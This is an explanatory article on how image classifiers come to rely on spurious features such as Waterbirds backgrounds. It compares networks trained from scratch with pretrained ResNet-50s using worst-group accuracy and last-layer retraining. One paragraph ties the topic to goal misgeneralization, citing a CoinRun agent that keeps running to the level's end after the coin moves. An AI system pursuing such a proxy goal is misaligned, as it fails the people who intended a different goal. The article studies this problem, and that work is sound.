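# Training from scratch versus pretrained backbones as models of spurious-feature reliance

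## The two training settings and how reliance on a spurious feature is measured

A spurious feature is a property of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not define it. A common example is the background of a bird photograph. Ducks mostly appear on water, so a classifier that has learned to recognize water will label most ducks correctly. The property that defines the label, here the type of bird, is called the core feature. Classifiers that rely on a spurious feature tend to do well on average but fail on inputs that lack the usual pairing, such as a photograph of a duck in a forest.

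Researchers study this failure in two training settings. In one, a neural network starts from random weights and is trained only on the task's data. In the other, it starts from weights already trained on a large general dataset. The two settings can lead to rather different conclusions about what goes wrong. On bird photographs, most pretrained networks had usable information about the core feature before training on the task, while networks trained from scratch ended up with much less of it. But on some simpler, constructed images, networks trained from scratch represented the core feature well even when their answers did not rely on it.

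### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes for water, and bamboo and broadleaf forests for land. In the training set, 95% of each bird type appears on the matching background and 5% on the other. The validation and test sets split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds, because otherwise there would be too few images of the rare combinations to score.

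A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, which gives Waterbirds four groups. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% | 466 |
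| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% | 133 |

Suppose a classifier uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land. It classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95.0%. The other 240 images make up the two minority groups, in which the background doesn't match the bird, and its accuracy on each of these groups is 0%. In the test set, half the images of each bird type have a mismatched background, so its accuracy is 50%. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set, which gives this classifier an average test accuracy of 95%.

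For this reason, reliance is measured with worst-group accuracy (WGA), the lowest test accuracy over all groups. The background-only classifier has a WGA of 0%, but so does a classifier that always answers "landbird", which has an average accuracy of 76.8% on the training mixture. To tell whether the background is the cause of a zero WGA, one also has to look at which groups fail.

### Starting from scratch and starting from pretrained weights

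Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization, adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss over the training examples. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1.2% of that average. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights (random initialization) and learns from the target data alone.

Fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on another task. The usual pretrained backbone for Waterbirds is ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The researcher replaces its output layer with a new one for the two bird types, then trains the whole network on Waterbirds. The two settings can use the same data and loss and differ only in their initial weights.

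The comparison bears on goal misgeneralization, an AI safety problem in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct. For example, an agent trained in the video game CoinRun, where the coin always stood at the end of the level, may keep running to the end after someone moves the coin. The intended goal corresponds to the core feature, and the proxy goal, which merely coincided with it during training, corresponds to the spurious feature. If the analogy holds, a small classifier can serve as a simple experimental stand-in for a system that is harder to study. The analogy is loose in at least one respect, because an observer has to infer an agent's goal from many actions but can test a classifier's reliance on the background directly by swapping the background behind a bird. The analogy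 also leaves open whether to use a classifier trained from scratch or one with a pretrained backbone.

### Representing a feature and using it

WGA measures the accuracy of a network's answers, but it shows little about the information inside the network. A network such as ResNet-50 has a feature extractor, the many layers that turn an image into a list of numbers (the features), and a last layer that weights those numbers and adds them up. WGA can be low because the features carry no information about the bird, or because they carry it but the last layer gives most of the weight to the background.

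Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a clear case in which a network represented the information needed to tell birds apart, but the background overrode it. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds without any minority examples, so background and label agreed in every training image. The network's worst-group accuracy (WGA) was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on test images that showed the birds against plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

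Plain grey is itself an unfamiliar background, though, so it may affect the network's prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this concern about a related test in which they blacked out a handwritten digit that served as the spurious feature, because a blank patch might look more like a 1 than a 0. Removing the spurious feature from the input is therefore an imperfect check on what the network represents. They instead left the images unchanged and fit a new last layer.

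### Last-layer retraining

They call the procedure deep feature reweighting (DFR). It goes as follows.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, throw away its last layer and freeze all the other weights.
2. Take held-out images that the network did not see in training, and balance the groups. Keep every image in the smallest group and draw a random sample of the same size from each of the others. With the Waterbirds validation set this gives 133 images per group, 532 in all.
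3. Run these images through the frozen network, record the features, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from them. The images are few compared with the features, so the fit includes a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. A split of the held-out data into halves serves to choose the strength of the penalty.
4. Repeat the fit ten times on different random balanced samples and average the coefficients.
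5. Use the averaged coefficients as the new last layer and measure WGA on the test set.

In the balanced sample, the background predicts the bird no better than chance, so weighting it does not help the regression. Because the layers below are frozen, any gain must come from information already in the features.

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and raised its worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 68.9% to 91.1% by retraining the last layer. They ran the same test on a network trained with group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimizes the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. That network's WGA was 90.7% with early stopping and 89.9% after last-layer retraining. On this evidence, group DRO had mostly improved the last layer, and its features were no better than those from ordinary training.

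### Four measurements that look alike

Studies of spurious features report several numbers that are all worst-group accuracies in percent and mean quite different things.

| Measurement | Weights below the last layer | Data for fitting the last layer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA as trained | After training on the target data | The skewed training set | Label |
| WGA after last-layer retraining | After training on the target data | Group-balanced held-out data | Label |
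| The same on the starting weights | Before any training on the target data | Group-balanced held-out data | Label |
| Decodability of the spurious feature | Before or after training | Group-balanced held-out data | Spurious feature |

Interpreting any of these measures requires knowing the chance level. On Waterbirds, a classifier that ignores the image predicts "landbird" with some fixed probability p. Its accuracy is p on the landbird groups and 1 − p on the waterbird groups, so the lower of the two cannot exceed 50%. With three classes, the limit is 33.3%. MultiNLI is a text dataset whose label is the relation between two sentences (contradiction, entailment or neutral) and whose spurious feature is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Chance is therefore 33.3% for the label and 50% for the spurious feature. A retrained last layer that scores 45% on the label is below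 chance on Waterbirds but well above it on MultiNLI.

WGA as trained varies considerably with the training recipe, even when the architecture and starting weights are the same. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but scored only 60.0% on the worst test group. When they stopped after one pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and WGA was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a classifier that uses only the background. A low WGA shows that the network fails on some group, but not whether its features lack information about the bird.

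A low score after last-layer retraining is better evidence that the core feature, here the bird, is missing, at least in a linearly readable form. The information might still be in an earlier layer or in a nonlinear form. Izmailov and colleagues also caution that retraining may not find the best linear classifier, so the score is best read as a rough lower bound on how well such a classifier could do. A high score shows that the bird is decodable, meaning that a linear classifier can read it from the features whether or not the network uses it.

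Two networks can have the same worst-group accuracy (WGA) but different faults. Suppose both have a WGA of 20% as trained, and retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced images raises the first to 90% but the second only to 50%. That repairs the first network, but the second needs its lower layers retrained, probably on different data.

A feature that scores high after retraining may have been present before the network was trained on the target data. To check, Izmailov and colleagues also applied the procedure to the starting weights. A feature that is already decodable at that point is inherited. On Waterbirds, the starting score is high for most of the pretrained networks they tried, so those networks probably learned little about birds from the target data. A low starting score rules out a ready-made feature, but pretraining may still have supplied parts that fine-tuning quickly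 combines into one. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so the same measurement gives a baseline for how much a linear classifier can get out of random features.

To measure how decodable the spurious feature is, one fits the last layer to predict the background instead of the bird. A high score does not establish that the original model relied on the background. In one set of runs on fine-tuned ResNet-50s, Izmailov and colleagues could decode the background with a WGA of about 91%, roughly the level they reported for the bird. Both features were available, but these scores do not show which one the original last layer used more. A low score is more useful here, since a barely decodable background is unlikely to explain poor WGA, though this again applies only to linear classifiers.

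### Limits of last-layer retraining as a measurement

The score depends on how one fits the last layer, and recent work suggests that the effect is substantial. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic regressions on the frozen features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, balancing the two bird types but not the backgrounds. They then whitened the same features (centred them, removed the correlations between them and scaled every direction to unit variance). This raised WGA on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points without changing the network that produced the features.

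The reason is that such regressions normally penalize large coefficients. We can split the features into uncorrelated directions, where direction j has variance λⱼ and the classifier gives weight vⱼ to one standard deviation along it. The standard squared penalty, with strength τ, then equals τ Σⱼ vⱼ²/λⱼ. For the same vⱼ, a direction with four times the variance incurs a quarter of the penalty. If the background accounts for more of the variance than the bird does, the fit leans towards the background even where the bird would separate the classes better. Whitening makes all the λⱼ equal, which removes this advantage.

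Whitening also raised DFR's scores on Waterbirds, so balancing the groups does not fully protect the measurement. On MultiNLI and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, whitening did not significantly change DFR's scores. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the spurious feature is the high-variance one, and they suspect that this is not true of negation words. They also cite earlier papers in which retraining the last layer was not enough to restore robustness.

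The gain from last-layer retraining also depends on the held-out data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining significantly outperformed ordinary training only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. Some of the same researchers had reported in 2023 that retraining helps even without group balancing. Hill and colleagues now attribute the gain on Waterbirds to retraining on its validation set, which is more balanced than its training set.

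None of this is a problem for DFR as Kirichenko and colleagues defined it, since the procedure is supposed to supply balance. But a low score from a skewed held-out set is weak evidence about the features, and scores from studies with different held-out sets are not directly comparable. Hill and colleagues also note that Waterbirds contains some incorrect labels, which makes a perfect score an unreasonable target.

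Finally, the procedure needs examples from every group, and some datasets lack them. Izmailov and colleagues also studied chest X-rays in which the label is a collapsed lung and the spurious feature is a chest drain used to treat it. As far as they could tell, no healthy patient in the data had a drain. Because they could not balance the groups, they fitted the last layer on all the validation images, and retraining gave smaller and less consistent gains than on the other datasets.

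## Image classifiers trained both ways on the same data

The most direct comparison keeps the architecture, training data and training recipe the same and changes only the starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 on four image datasets. One network started from random weights, and four others started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, each with a different method. One method, supervised pretraining, trains the network to predict the ImageNet labels. The other three, DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, don't use the labels and train the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same photograph, such as two different crops.

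Waterbirds was one of the four datasets. In CelebA, the label is whether a person has blond hair and the spurious feature is gender, because 94% of the blond people in the data are women. The satellite images show 62 types of building or land use. The groups there are world regions, so WGA is the accuracy in whichever region the network handles worst. For the chest X-rays the score is AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where chance is 50%. These are the worst-group scores after last-layer retraining, in percent:

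| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | Satellite images | Chest X-rays (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
| Supervised | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
| DINO | 89 | 89 | 40 | 74 |
| SimCLR | 85 | 89 | 41 | 72 |
| Barlow Twins | 88 | 87 | 45 | 68 |

The model trained from scratch scores 29 to 38 points lower than the pretrained ones on Waterbirds and 12 to 17 points lower on the satellite images, but only 1 to 3 points lower on CelebA. On the X-rays it scores one point higher than Barlow Twins, although last-layer retraining is a less reliable measure there.

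The 56% on Waterbirds is barely above 50%, the most a classifier that ignores the bird can score, so the features can hold very little information about the bird. The 28% on satellite images is lower, but it is far above chance for 62 classes. On CelebA, a network without pretraining represented hair colour almost as well as the pretrained networks did. So networks trained from scratch on spuriously correlated data don't always fail to represent the core feature, even when the data are photographs, though they do fail on Waterbirds, the most popular benchmark.

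### What the ImageNet weights already contained

The large gap on Waterbirds might mean that pretraining helps a network learn about birds from the target data, or that the pretrained network could already tell the birds apart. To find out, Izmailov and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50, without first fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds, and got a WGA of 88.2%. Fine-tuning the whole network on the training set first raised this to 92.9%.

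Fine-tuning probably added between 3 and 6 points. The exact gain is uncertain because their other experiments with nominally the same set-up gave 91.1% (an average over three runs) and 94% (the supervised row above). Even so, most of the fine-tuned network's ability to classify birds was available before it was trained on any Waterbirds images.

The effect is stronger for a larger network with more pretraining. ConvNext Large is a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. With the pretrained network frozen and a new last layer added, it scored 94%, compared with 94.3% after the network was trained on Waterbirds. Group DRO, a method designed to reduce reliance on spurious features, reaches about 91% with a ResNet-50.

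Izmailov and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in ImageNet-22k. A network that has learned to tell a gull from a warbler needs only a linear layer to sort the species into two groups. They conclude that researchers should not use Waterbirds as a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

Overlap in the labels is only part of the explanation, though. DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins never use the ImageNet labels, and networks pretrained with them still reached 85% to 89%. Going by the table, the labels account for perhaps 5 to 9 of the 38 points that separate supervised pretraining from a random start, and pretraining on the photographs alone accounts for the rest. Those photographs include many birds, so we can't tell from this comparison how well a network would do if its pretraining data contained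 none.

The speed of fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds for 100 passes through the data. Its score after last-layer retraining was near its best within five passes and changed little over the remaining 95.

Waterbirds is an extreme case among the four datasets. On the other three, training on the target data improved every tested network's score. Pretraining still accounts for much of the performance on CelebA. ConvNext XLarge, pretrained on ImageNet-22k, scored 88.3% without being trained on CelebA, while the best network trained on CelebA scored 92.2%. Training also made gender harder to decode from the features of many CelebA networks, so fine-tuning can remove some information about a spurious feature as well as add information about the core one.

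The satellite images are probably the most informative of the four datasets here. They look little like ImageNet photographs, and Izmailov and colleagues chose them partly because a network has to learn the relevant features from the data rather than simply transfer them. Pretraining still raised WGA from 28% to between 40% and 45%. Pretrained weights can therefore also help by making new features easier to learn. MultiNLI, a text dataset discussed later, is another example.

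### Accuracy without retraining the last layer

The scores above measure what a network represents. Two other studies report how networks trained both ways actually classify the Waterbirds test images.

*Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes* (Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues, 2023) used ViT-Base, a vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, so its results are not directly comparable with those for ResNet-50. The paper compared ordinary training with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains one network and then trains a second with extra weight on the training images the first misclassified. On Waterbirds these are likely to be mostly birds on atypical backgrounds, so JTT weakens the correlation between bird type and background without needing group labels for the training set.

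They also picked the final network in two ways, by its average accuracy on the validation set or by its worst-group accuracy there. The second way requires group labels for the validation images. These are their results on the test set, in percent and averaged over five runs:

| Training method | Network chosen by | From scratch: average | From scratch: WGA | Pretrained: average | Pretrained: WGA |
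|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Average accuracy | 65.1 | 4.5 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| Ordinary | Worst-group accuracy | 53.3 | 10.1 | 94.1 | 85.4 |
| JTT | Average accuracy | 67.0 | 10.8 | 95.6 | 82.1 |
| JTT | Worst-group accuracy | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 | 85.9 |

With ordinary training and no group labels, pretraining raises worst-group accuracy (WGA) from 4.5% to 80.1%. Average accuracy from scratch is also poor, at 65.1%. Landbirds make up 933 of the 1,199 validation images, so if the test set has the same mix, a classifier that always answers "landbird" would do better, at 78%.

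We can check whether these from-scratch results require any knowledge of birds. Take a classifier that looks only at the background. It answers "waterbird" for a fraction a of the images with water and a fraction b of the images with land. Half of the images of each bird type have each background, so its average accuracy is

0.778 − 0.278(a + b).

If a is 41% and b is 4.5%, waterbirds on land are the worst group, with an accuracy of 4.5%, and the average accuracy is 65.1%. Ordinary training from scratch gave exactly these figures. A classifier that had learned nothing about birds could therefore produce the same results, though this doesn't prove that the networks had learned nothing about them.

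JTT's 49.9% is the best from-scratch WGA in the table, but random guessing would get 50%. Its average accuracy of 56.2% is about 6 points above chance, so these networks may have learned a little about birds. JTT seems mostly to have stopped them from relying on the background without giving them much else to rely on.

Methods rank differently with and without pretraining. From scratch, JTT beats ordinary training by almost 40 points when group labels guide the choice of network. With pretraining, the difference is half a point. Kulkarni and colleagues' own method adds a second task, filling in hidden parts of the images, and a penalty on the size of the features. It has the best WGA of the three with pretraining (87.5%) but only 12.0% from scratch, far below JTT. They suggest that a network can't learn to fill in images well from such a small dataset, so the second task provides no useful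 constraint.

They also warn against assuming that group robustness results hold for pretrained networks because, they say, most earlier work trained from scratch. The warning is sensible, but their description of earlier work seems wrong for these benchmarks. According to Izmailov and colleagues, almost all papers on Waterbirds and CelebA use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

A second comparison, with ResNet-50, gives similar results. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports an average accuracy of 63.6% and a WGA of 5.7% from scratch, against 89.1% and 63.9% with ImageNet pretraining. (The main text gives the from-scratch average as 63.9%, which may be a copying error, since that is also the pretrained networks' WGA.) The background-only classifier can match these from-scratch figures too, with a at about 45% and b at 5.7%. So the failure isn't limited to vision transformers,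 which generally need more training data than convolutional networks.

### Pretraining also changes which spurious features matter

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reflects reliance on the background, since the background defines the groups, but it can miss reliance on other spurious features. Shah and colleagues looked for such features without specifying them in advance. Their method, ModelDiff, compares two training procedures by identifying which training images affect the prediction on each test image.

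For each procedure, they trained networks on 50,000 random halves of the training set and recorded the output on every test image x. A linear regression then predicts that output from the list of training images that the network saw:

f(x, S′) ≈ θₓ · 1_S′

S′ is the included half of the training set, 1_S′ is a vector with a 1 for each image in S′ and a 0 for each image left out, and θₓ has one weight per training image. A large weight means including that image considerably changes the answer on x.

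Every test image has two such vectors, one for training from scratch and one for fine-tuning. ModelDiff scales both to length 1 and subtracts from one vector its projection onto the other. The remainder describes influences specific to that vector's training procedure. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test set. The researchers then look at the test images whose remainders align with each direction and try to guess what the images have in common.

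One such set, specific to training from scratch, contained yellow birds with the label "landbird". Another, specific to the pretrained networks, contained landbirds with human faces in the background. Shah and colleagues tested whether yellow color and human faces affected the networks' predictions by pasting patches of each into test images and averaging the change in confidence over all test images and 500 networks per procedure. A yellow square raised the from-scratch networks' confidence in "landbird" and slightly lowered the pretrained networks' confidence. A human face in the background raised the pretrained networks' confidence and had almost no effect on the from-scratch networks.

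The paper reports two sets of figures for these effects. In one, the yellow square changes confidence by +12% in networks trained from scratch and −4% in pretrained ones, and the face changes it by −1% and +4%. In the other, the changes are +9% and −2% for the square, and 0% and +3% for the face. The two sets probably differ because they refer to patches of different sizes, and a larger patch widens the gap between the two kinds of network. The +12% is for a square 40 pixels wide, which covers about 3% of the image. The direction of the effects is therefore more meaningful than any single number.

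For test images with faces, the training images that mattered specifically to the pretrained networks also had faces in the background. This suggests that faces and landbirds are associated in the Waterbirds data itself. Networks trained from scratch were exposed to the same association but may have had no usable feature for faces. ImageNet pretraining probably supplied one, which the networks then learned to use during fine-tuning. If so, pretrained networks inherit potentially spurious features along with useful ones.

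Some landbirds are themselves yellow, so the effect of the yellow patch shows that the from-scratch networks had learned something about the birds and not only their surroundings, if only a colour. But the training images behind this effect also included yellow objects in the background, and detecting a colour is a poor substitute for recognizing the species.

Both effects are small compared with the effect of the background. The training settings also differed slightly, although Shah and colleagues describe them as identical apart from pretraining. The from-scratch networks started with a learning rate of 0.01, which fell over time, while the pretrained ones used a constant 0.005. This difference alone seems unlikely to make a network respond to faces, particularly since a smaller pretrained network, ResNet-18, responded to both patches in much the same way as the pretrained ResNet-50.

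### Too few images or too strong a correlation?

So far we have compared networks on a training set that is both skewed and small. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, or about 24 for each of 200 bird species. A network that starts from random weights may be unable to learn to recognize birds from so few photographs, whatever the backgrounds. If so, we would learn little about spurious correlations from its failure.

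For pretrained networks, Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two by running the grey-background test described earlier on several versions of the training set:

| Training images | WGA on ordinary test images | WGA on grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% of images | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
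| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

As the correlation goes from absent to perfect, WGA falls by more than 50 points on ordinary images but stays within about a point on grey backgrounds. The correlation changes how much the network relies on the bird but hardly affects its ability to recognize one. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's raw score for each class is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so removing the background leaves the bird's contribution largely intact.

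The last row shows that a low WGA need not come from a spurious correlation. A network fine-tuned only on grey backgrounds could not have learned from Waterbirds that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on ordinary test images. Presumably, landscapes it had not seen during fine-tuning were distracting enough to cause errors by themselves.

Every network in the table started from ImageNet weights, which yield a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% before any training on Waterbirds. The steady 94% on grey backgrounds may therefore mostly reflect features that fine-tuning left in place. The experiment shows that the correlation doesn't destroy a bird feature learned in pretraining, but it leaves open whether the correlation prevents a network trained from scratch from learning one.

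In the experiments of Izmailov and colleagues, the disadvantage of a random start shrinks as the training set grows. It is 29 to 38 points on Waterbirds (4,795 images), 12 to 17 points on the satellite data (about 77,000) and 1 to 3 points on CelebA (162,770). The networks also processed more images in total on the larger datasets. A hundred passes through Waterbirds come to about 480,000 images, while 20 passes through the satellite and CelebA data come to 1.5 million and 3.3 million. Both patterns fit the small-dataset explanation.

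But CelebA also has a much weaker correlation than the 94% figure suggests. Most blond people in the training set are women, but only 24% of the women are blond (22,880 blond, 71,629 non-blond). A classifier given only the person's gender could do no better than to answer "not blond" for everyone, which is right 85% of the time. A network has to use the hair to improve on that, whereas on Waterbirds it can reach 95% accuracy on the training set from the background alone. The small gap on CelebA might therefore be due to the larger dataset, the weaker correlation or the simplicity of hair colour as a feature.

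The satellite images are better evidence for the small-dataset explanation. They are difficult mainly because some regions have few images (Africa has 1,582, or 2% of the training set), not because the region gives away the answer. Izmailov and colleagues explicitly do not want the classifier to ignore the region. Classifiers trained from a random start still scored 12 or more points lower, even with no strong shortcut to compete with the core feature. Some of the advantage of pretraining therefore comes simply from having seen more images.

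JTT from scratch gives a further hint that the correlation wasn't the main obstacle. If it were, weakening it should have helped the network learn about birds, but WGA rose only to the level of coin flipping. This evidence is weak because JTT gives extra weight to whichever images the first network got wrong, and the training set has only 240 images with a mismatched background, 56 of them waterbirds on land. Repeating those few images many times doesn't provide the variety of a balanced dataset.

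The two explanations are hard to separate because the skew makes a small dataset effectively much smaller. In 4,555 of the training images, the bird and the background lead to the same answer, so a network that has already learned the background gains little from learning the bird as well. A pretrained network is less affected because it already has a bird feature and needs the other 240 images only to give that feature more weight.

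The training recipe is a third possible cause. Izmailov and colleagues used one default recipe, adapted from earlier fine-tuning experiments, for all starting weights and did not tune it for the random start. Kulkarni and colleagues tried two learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0001, which they describe as fine-tuning rates. The highest rate that any of the three studies used on Waterbirds was 0.01, by Shah and colleagues. This could matter, since *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Barsbey, 2025) found that higher learning rates tend to make networks more robust to a spurious feature in Double MNIST, a dataset built from handwritten digits. A better recipe might raise the from-scratch scores on Waterbirds somewhat. But it would be surprising if tuning closed a gap of 30 points or more, because networks trained with three different recipes and two architectures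 all scored close to what a network could achieve without recognizing birds.

The most useful experiment would be to repeat the one by Kirichenko and colleagues with random starting weights. Izmailov and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues and Shah and colleagues all trained their from-scratch networks on the standard, skewed training set, so their results can't replace this experiment. If a network trained from scratch on 4,795 images with balanced or grey backgrounds still scored around 56% after last-layer retraining, the lack of data would be the cause of the low score, whereas a score of 80% would mean that the cause was the correlation. The first outcome seems more likely because of the satellite results, and because networks trained from scratch did represent the core feature on most versions of Dominoes, a set of constructed images with a simpler core feature and a spurious correlation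 at least as strong.

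## Networks trained from scratch on constructed data

With constructed images, researchers can vary the strength of a correlation and the difficulty of the core feature separately. They can also test whether random starting weights are enough to explain why networks trained from scratch fail to represent the core feature on Waterbirds. The weights don't seem to be enough, because networks trained from scratch on the best-known constructed images represent the core feature well as long as the correlation is below 100%.

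### Dominoes

A Dominoes image consists of two small pictures, one above the other. In the version that Kirichenko and colleagues used, the top half shows a 0 or 1 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The bottom half, which defines the label and is harder to classify, shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress (from Fashion-MNIST), or a car or a truck (from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs). The top digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images, while the test set contains equal numbers of each combination.

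They trained a ResNet-20, a small relative of ResNet-50, from random weights and measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) in three ways:

- on ordinary test images
- on test images with the top half blacked out
- on ordinary test images again, after fitting a linear readout of the core feature to the frozen network with group-balanced data.

As an upper limit, they also trained and tested a network on images without the top digit.

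At 100% correlation, WGA on ordinary images was 0% for all three kinds of bottom half, as it would be for a network that uses only the top digit. At 95% and 99%, the networks made some use of the core feature on ordinary images and did better with the top half blacked out. The linear readout came close to the upper limit for all three kinds of bottom half, including cars and trucks. So a ResNet-20 trained from random weights on data with a 99% spurious correlation can still learn to tell cars from trucks.

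A good readout doesn't prove that the network learned the core feature, though. Features learned for recognizing a 0 or a 1, such as edges and curves, may also help to distinguish a coat from a dress. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on the top digits alone and then fitted the readout on full Dominoes images:

| Bottom half | Readout from a network trained on top digits only | Readout after training at 100% correlation | Readout after training at 95% or 99% |
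|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 92.5% | 99% | Close to the upper limit |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% | Similar to the top-digit network | Close to the upper limit |
| Car or truck | 61.4% | Similar to the top-digit network | Close to the upper limit |

At 100% correlation, the readout for clothing is accurate, but it is about as accurate on a network that learned only to recognize a 0 or a 1. For cars and trucks, the score is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only the pair of digits therefore gives clear evidence that the network learned about the core feature.

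ColorMNIST gives a similar picture with finer steps. The label is one of five pairs of digits (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on) and the spurious feature is the digit's colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on it from scratch and report these worst-group scores, in percent:

| Correlation | None | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 94.5 | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
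| After last-layer retraining | – | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Compared with no correlation, a 95% correlation lowers worst-group accuracy by more than 50 points before retraining but by only about 3 points after it. On Waterbirds, which also has a 95% correlation, Kirichenko and colleagues got 53.9% from a ResNet-50 trained from scratch after the same procedure, close to the 56% that Izmailov and colleagues found. Random starting weights and a 95% correlation are therefore not enough to explain the failure on Waterbirds. The bird must also be harder to learn than a digit from the images available. The 77.3% at perfect correlation is difficult to interpret because there is no baseline like the one for Dominoes.

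### Experiments in which networks ignored or lost the core feature

Two earlier papers reached more pessimistic conclusions. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple functions. It measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one, since all positive examples lie on one side of a point. In a "7-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in seven bands along a line, so the boundary needs six.

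Their test replaces a feature's values with random ones unrelated to the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when the simple feature is randomized but stays the same when all the others are, the network relies on the simple feature alone. Networks did so even when the data contained one linear feature and 249 complex ones that predicted the label equally well. They had enough capacity and data to learn the complex features, since networks trained without the linear feature used them to reach 100% accuracy. On Dominoes with cars and trucks, four standard image architectures also relied only on the digit, although GoogLeNet could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy.

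The bias persisted when the simple feature was less reliable. In one dataset, the linear feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each 7-slab feature predicted it perfectly. Test accuracy was about 95% and fell to 50% when the linear feature was randomized. Training accuracy was at least 98%, so the networks had presumably memorized many of the exceptions without learning the slabs.

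*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used linear readouts to compare the features recoverable from trained and untrained networks, on images of shapes that varied in texture and colour. Colour was perfectly readable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, so a high readout score after training needs an untrained baseline. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. The less well represented feature was sometimes less readable than before training.

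They found a more severe case with strings of 32 bits. An easy feature could be computed linearly from half of the bits, while a hard one required an XOR of bits in the other half (whether an odd number of them are 1). The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already preferred the easy one when it matched 80% of the time. The hard feature could be read out reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear readouts did little better. Here the more predictive feature was missing from the final hidden layer, even though many of the individual bits could still be recovered.

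### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Core feature | Label matches core / spurious feature | Measurement | Result for the core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | Car or truck | 100% / 95–99% | Linear readout | Readable |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, Dominoes | Car or truck | 100% / 100% | Linear readout | Barely readable |
| Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, Dominoes | Car or truck | 100% / 100% | Reliance | Unused |
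| Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, slabs | 7-slab | 100% / 95% | Reliance | Unused |
| Hermann and Lampinen, bits | XOR | 90% / 80% | Reliance and readout | Little used, hard to read |

The two Dominoes studies are consistent. At 100% correlation, both found that the network's predictions follow the digit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues didn't fit a readout, so their test couldn't detect a feature that the network represents but doesn't use. They also didn't test weaker correlations on Dominoes, at which Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network learned the core feature well.

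The difficulty of the core feature is a more likely explanation for the slab result than correlation strength, since the simple feature was only 95% reliable there. However, a reliance test can't show whether the slabs were readable.

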